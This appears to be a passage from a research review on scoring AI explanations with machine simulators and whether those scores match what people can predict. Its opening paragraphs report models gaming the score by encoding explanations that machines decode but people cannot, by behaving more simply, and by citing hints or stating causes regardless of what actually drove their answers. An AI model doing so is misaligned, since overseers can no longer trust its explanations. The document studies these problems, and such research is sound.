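Once a machine can score explanations, developers can train models to raise the score. In 2020, Hase and colleagues rewarded a model when a simulator could predict its output from its explanation, and penalised explanations that merely restated the output, since restating it is the easiest way to earn the reward. LAS improved in some settings. Models can also learn subtler codes. Treviso and Martins had found that their explainer learned to choose words that a machine reader could decode but people could not.

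*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the same idea to current language models, scoring an explanation by how well a simulator can use it to predict the model's behaviour. Its example of an easy-to-use explanation is that the model refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a foolish policy, but an accurate description of it would show an auditor exactly where the model refuses too much or too little. The example also shows that a model can score better either by describing its behaviour more accurately or by behaving more simply.

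How far such training generalises is uncertain. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained chains of thought with a simulator that was told not to assume the model would answer correctly. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this method improved results by 35 points on questions with planted hints, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

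Karvonen and colleagues first used the results of their own prompt edits to train models to predict whether a given edit would change the models' behaviour. The trained models did well, even on types of prompt absent from the training data, and predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when reading the same conversation. But their success didn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. When Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were both trained on identical data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Earlier studies of this question disagree, and a test of trained predictions may miss whatever gave Mayne and colleagues' models their small advantage.

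Training models to write full explanations was less successful. On questions with planted hints, the larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model mostly learned to cite the hint whether or not it had affected the answer. When the hint was a user's opinion on a moral question, the model cited it in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82% of the cases where it had not.

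The trained explanations helped the weakest simulators predict behaviour in ordinary conversations, but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. The explaining models had learned to describe specific causes and experiments with confidence, and were often wrong. The study had no human readers, so it can't show whether people would benefit like the weak simulators or be misled like the strong ones.

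## Do automatic scores agree with what people can predict?

Automatic scores are a good substitute for testing people only if they lead to the same conclusions. Agreement can mean three things. A machine simulator might give the same answer as a person on each item, it might gain as much accuracy from an explanation as people do, or it might rank explanation methods in the same order.

Any one of these can hold without the others. Suppose people and three machine simulators predict a model's outputs on 100 yes-or-no questions, first without explanations and then with explanations from methods A and B. The numbers in this table are invented.

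| | Correct without explanations | Correct with A | Correct with B | Same answer as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 62 | 66 | |
| Simulator 1 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 56 to 64 |
| Simulator 2 | 60 | 62 | 66 | 52 to 55 |
| Simulator 3 | 60 | 65 | 63 | 97 to 100 |

Simulator 1 ranks B above A, as people do, but it gains 10 points with A and 15 with B, while people gain 2 and 6. Simulator 2 has exactly the same gains as people, but its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, so it gives the same answer only slightly more than half the time. Simulator 3 gives nearly all the same answers as people but ranks A above B. They differ on three answers with A, which only the simulator gets right, and three with B, which only people get right. Gains from explanations are often this small, so a few answers can reverse a ranking.

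A developer choosing between A and B only needs to know which is better, but the size of the gain matters when deciding whether explanations are worth showing to users at all.

### The same answer on the same item

Chen and colleagues checked item-level agreement before letting GPT-4 replace people on their second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

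κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random in their usual proportions. Two people who both answer "yes" 90% of the time would agree on 82% of items by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.50.

| Raters | StrategyQA | Preferred replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
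| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with a person almost as well as another person did, but neither agreed very closely, with a kappa of about 0.5. Readers could infer "yes", infer "no" or decide that the explanation didn't settle the question. If they used the three options equally often, that kappa would mean the same response on roughly two-thirds of the questions.

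GPT-4 agreed with people on preferred replies slightly more than people agreed with each other. This was a low standard to match, because people agreed only weakly on what the explanations implied (kappa 0.27). Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's annotations are less noisy than human ones, which may be true. But GPT-4 was also one of the two models being explained, so it could have predicted its own answers by answering the questions itself. With GPT-4 as the simulator, average precision was about 92% for its own explanations and 86% for GPT-3.5's.

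Without a baseline, these kappas can't show whether GPT-4 and people gained the same amount from the explanations.

Hase and colleagues did compare gains item by item. Three of the researchers stood in for T5, their machine simulator, and made its three predictions for each of 600 explanations. In the table, +1 again marks an explanation that corrected a wrong prediction, −1 one that made a right prediction wrong, and 0 one that made no difference.

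| Effect on T5 | −1 for people | 0 for people | +1 for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| 0 | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| +1 | 5 | 104 | 50 |

T5 and the researchers had the same score for 351 explanations, or 58.5%. But most scores were zero, so they would have agreed on about 49% by chance, and kappa is only 0.18. Hase and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.29 and call it moderate. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped the researchers, who could often predict the output from the input alone. Only 23 of the 85 explanations that misled T5 also misled the researchers.

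T5 and the researchers agreed much better about label leakage. T5's labels for whether an explanation gave away the answer matched the researchers' in 468 of 600 cases (kappa about 0.50). Most of the disagreements were leaks that the researchers found and T5 missed. T5 was fairly good at detecting leaks but poor at identifying which explanations would change a person's prediction.

One reason may be that T5 had trained on the target model's outputs, while the researchers had no training phase. Hase and colleagues found that T5 was better at predicting the model and people were better at predicting other people's labels. The average difference in accuracy was 12.8 points.

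Hong and Roth compared their student volunteers with two language models, which they call judges. The main text reports results for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave the same answer as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. The appendix also covers the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, which matched people's answers 56.6% of the time on average, both with and without explanations.

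These results aren't enough to calculate kappa because the paper doesn't give the share of "yes" answers. Chance agreement would be 50% if people and the judge each answered "yes" half the time, but 58% if each did so 30% of the time. In the second case, an observed agreement of 60% would be barely above chance.

Without explanations, the volunteers were right 61.4% of the time, and the weaker judge was right about 84% of the time when it gave an answer. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would give the same answer on 0.84 × 0.614 + 0.16 × 0.386, or about 58%, of the questions. The observed agreement was barely higher, at 60%. This comparison is rough, because the 84% comes from the whole dataset and the volunteers saw only a small part of it. But it suggests that the judge and the volunteers agreed mainly because both were often right, and that the questions volunteers found hard were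 not especially hard for the judge.

Machine simulators agree with each other much more closely. Three that Poché and colleagues tested gave the same answer on about 85% of items, but this could be because they use the same shortcuts. Adding more machine simulators therefore doesn't replace checking against people.

### The size of the gain

Hong and Roth report that explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker machine judge and 15 points for the stronger one. People's accuracy rose by two points. If these figures are taken at face value, results from machine simulators overstate the benefit to people many times over.

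But people had to choose "yes" or "no" every time, while the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. A judge could therefore gain accuracy just by answering more often. The next table shows how much this matters for GPT-4's explanations, the only ones people saw. It averages the appendix figures over the seven kinds of follow-up question and both types of explanation.

| | Questions answered (%) | Correct, out of all questions (%) | Correct, out of those answered (%) |
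|---|---|---|---|
| People, without explanation | 100 | 61 | 61 |
| People, with explanation | 100 | 63 | 63 |
| Weaker judge, without | 53 | 44 | 84 |
| Weaker judge, with | 84 | 74 | 86 |
| Stronger judge, without | 65 | 55 | 84 |
| Stronger judge, with | 82 | 72 | 87 |

Explanations raised the judges' accuracy on the questions they answered by only two or three points, about as much as they raised people's. This comparison understates how much the explanations helped the judges, who answered many more questions with explanations than without, presumably including harder ones, and did not become less accurate.

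A fairer method is to treat each refusal to guess as a coin toss. The weaker judge would then have gone from about 68% to 82%, and the stronger one from 72% to 81%. These gains of roughly 15 and 9 points are still well above people's gain of two, but the difference is about half what it was. The difference might shrink further if the judges had been forced to guess, since they would probably have done better than coin tosses.

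The questions also differed, because people saw follow-ups to 50 original questions while the judges worked through the full dataset. When the follow-up added facts to the original question, explanations helped people most, by six points, but helped the stronger judge least, by between one and two points. That judge already got about 96% of these questions right without explanations, so it had little room to improve. The six-point gain may be chance because there were so few human answers, but these results give no evidence that a judge's gain on one kind of question predicts people's gain on it.

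The totals in the study by Hase and colleagues are much closer. Explanations helped T5 on 159 of the 600 items and misled it on 85, a net gain of 74 correct predictions, or 12.3 points. The researchers' net gain was 48, or 8 points. As with the second simulator in the invented example, the two readers disagreed about many individual explanations but had fairly similar overall gains. The researchers chose the items to include roughly equal numbers of each kind of explanation, so neither figure estimates the gain on a normal sample. The researchers were also experts who had designed the metric, and other readers might gain more or less.

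### The same ranking of methods

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed SimEvals, a way to decide which explanation methods are worth testing on people. SimEvals trains a machine-learning model, called an agent, on the same information that participants would see. The agent's accuracy on new questions indicates how much useful information the explanations contain. The agent is not a language model, so it can't use general knowledge to solve the task.

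They compared agents with people on three tasks that used tables of data: predicting a model's output, predicting whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting a flaw in the model's training data, where some people's ages had been replaced by the average. For the first task, they took the human results from Hase and Bansal's study. For the other two, they ran new experiments with 20 people for each kind of explanation. Each person answered 15 questions with feedback and then 15 without.

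The explanation methods included LIME, Anchor, SHAP and a generalised additive model (GAM). SHAP gives each feature a weight based on Shapley values. A GAM adds up a separate effect for each feature, so a reader can inspect each one. The table shows each method's gain over no explanation, in percentage points. For the first two tasks, it shows results for agents trained on 16 examples, about as many as people saw.

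| Task | Explanation | Agents' gain | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| | Anchor | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 38.9 | 20.8 |
| | GAM | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| | SHAP | −3.1 | −7.2 |
| Detect flawed training data | SHAP | 32.7 | 26.7 |
| | GAM | 32.7 | 23.7 |
| | LIME | 8.6 | 7.3 |

The method that helped the agents most also helped people most in the first two tasks, and in the third the top two methods were the same for both. Methods that differed greatly for the agents also differed greatly for people. On the second task, for example, LIME was the only explanation that helped either agents or people. This is the best evidence that an automatic test can predict which explanations will help people.

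The gains on the first task may be nearly identical partly by luck, because the agents and people were tested differently. The agents received an explanation of each item they had to predict, and LIME's weights for an item largely reveal the output. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people could not see explanations while predicting. The human figures also appear to cover all of Hase and Bansal's tests on tabular data, which combine forward and counterfactual simulation. With a different number of training examples, the agents' gain from LIME was as high as 16 points.

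Smaller differences between agents are less reliable. On the second task, agents trained on 16 examples ranked all four conditions in the same order as people did. Agents trained on 1,000 examples scored higher with SHAP and GAM than with no explanation, although people had scored lowest with those two. None of these differences was significant for people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on clear gaps between agents and not to use an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy. With LIME on the second task, agents were right 94.5% of the time and people 69.4%, partly because some participants never learned how to use the weights.

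LIME was the most helpful method for predicting the effect of a change and the least helpful for finding flawed data. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the task, which is a problem for any metric that gives an explanation a single score. SimEvals avoids this problem by training a separate agent for each task, but a faithfulness metric such as comprehensiveness does not take the reader's task into account.

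One study compared faithfulness metrics with human predictions on text. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested SHAP, LIME and Anchor on three detectors that classify documents as written by a person or by ChatGPT. One of their two faithfulness tests removed the words that an explanation marked as most important and checked whether the detector's classification changed, much as comprehensiveness does.

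The other test mixed sentences from human-written and machine-written documents. If the detector labelled the mixture "machine", a faithful explanation should give the most weight to a word from a machine-written sentence. This avoids testing the detector on text with missing words, where the gaps might look like a sign of human or machine writing. But it assumes the detector based its label on sentences from the matching source. If the detector relied on something else, a faithful explanation would score badly.

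The human test followed Hase and Bansal's forward design, except that the researchers chose pairs of documents with similar explanations instead of choosing documents at random. They did this because people would struggle to learn general rules from a few documents. Similar pairs make it easier for a good explanation to help, so the gain may be larger than it would be with randomly chosen documents.

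SHAP did best on the automatic tests and helped people most in predicting the detectors' outputs. LIME made people's predictions worse, even though participants rated it the most useful. The automatic tests therefore identified the most helpful method, unlike participants' ratings, but with only three methods, a random choice would be right a third of the time. The tests also didn't consistently rank LIME above or below Anchor, so they didn't clearly show that LIME would hurt people's predictions most. As in other before-and-after studies, practice could also have affected people's scores.

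None of these studies compares sufficiency or comprehensiveness with human predictions for a select-then-predict model. Treviso and Martins came closest when they gave the same extracted words to people and to a machine reader, but they measured whether each could recover the label. Results for SHAP and LIME may not apply to select-then-predict models, because sufficiency is zero by construction in these models and so can't rank their rationales. Comprehensiveness could still rank them, but whether people would predict the model's output better with higher-scoring rationales is an open question.

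### When researchers assume the scores agree

Wiegreffe and colleagues later cite the study by Hase and colleagues as evidence that automatic simulatability metrics have a "moderate to high correlation" with human scores from both experts and crowd workers. For experts, this claim rests on the correlations of 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for gains.

The crowd workers rated explanations from 1 to 5 and made no predictions. Their ratings rose with T5's accuracy, most clearly when the explanation leaked the answer, but not with the gain. Among leaking explanations for commonsense questions, those that misled T5 averaged 2.39 and those that helped it averaged 2.58, a difference well within the margin of error. This result doesn't validate the metric, but it doesn't count against it either, since people's ratings are a poor guide to what helps them predict a model.

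Wiegreffe and colleagues also had one of their team score 60 examples from each of two datasets by hand, and these scores agreed with the automatic score 82.5% of the time. The automatic score measures whether a rationale helps T5 find the correct answer, so this is evidence about learning the task and not about predicting what a model will do. If most rationales made no difference, much of the agreement could also be chance.

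*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) describes the link between automatic scores and what people can predict as an "established positive correlation". The study trains a second model with the same architecture as the target to predict the target's outputs, and uses that model's gain to estimate how useful explanations are to people. This is an unusual substitute for a person, because the second model may learn from the same patterns in the text as the target, including ones that no person would notice.

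*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also used no human participants, although its conclusions are about trust and decision-making. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned SHAP weights into short written explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, and the same two language models then served as the readers. The explanation method had earned high scores for writing quality in earlier work, but the explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks. For example, when predicting how a change to the inputs would affect the forecast, the readers were right 53.3% of the time without the explanations and 57.9% with them.

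The readers had the SHAP weights in both conditions, so the text mostly restated information they already had. The text made the readers worse at one task, in which the researchers altered the inputs to make the forecasts unreliable. The readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without the text and only 15% with it.

In another task, the language models acting as readers raised their average confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 when they saw an explanation, and to 3.90 when they saw one written for a different week. Their accuracy hardly changed. The volunteers in Hong and Roth's study also gained far more confidence than accuracy, but they always saw the right explanation. An experiment that gave people mismatched explanations could test whether they react the same way as the models. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that well-written explanations would mislead people even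 more than they misled the models, and call for human studies to test this.
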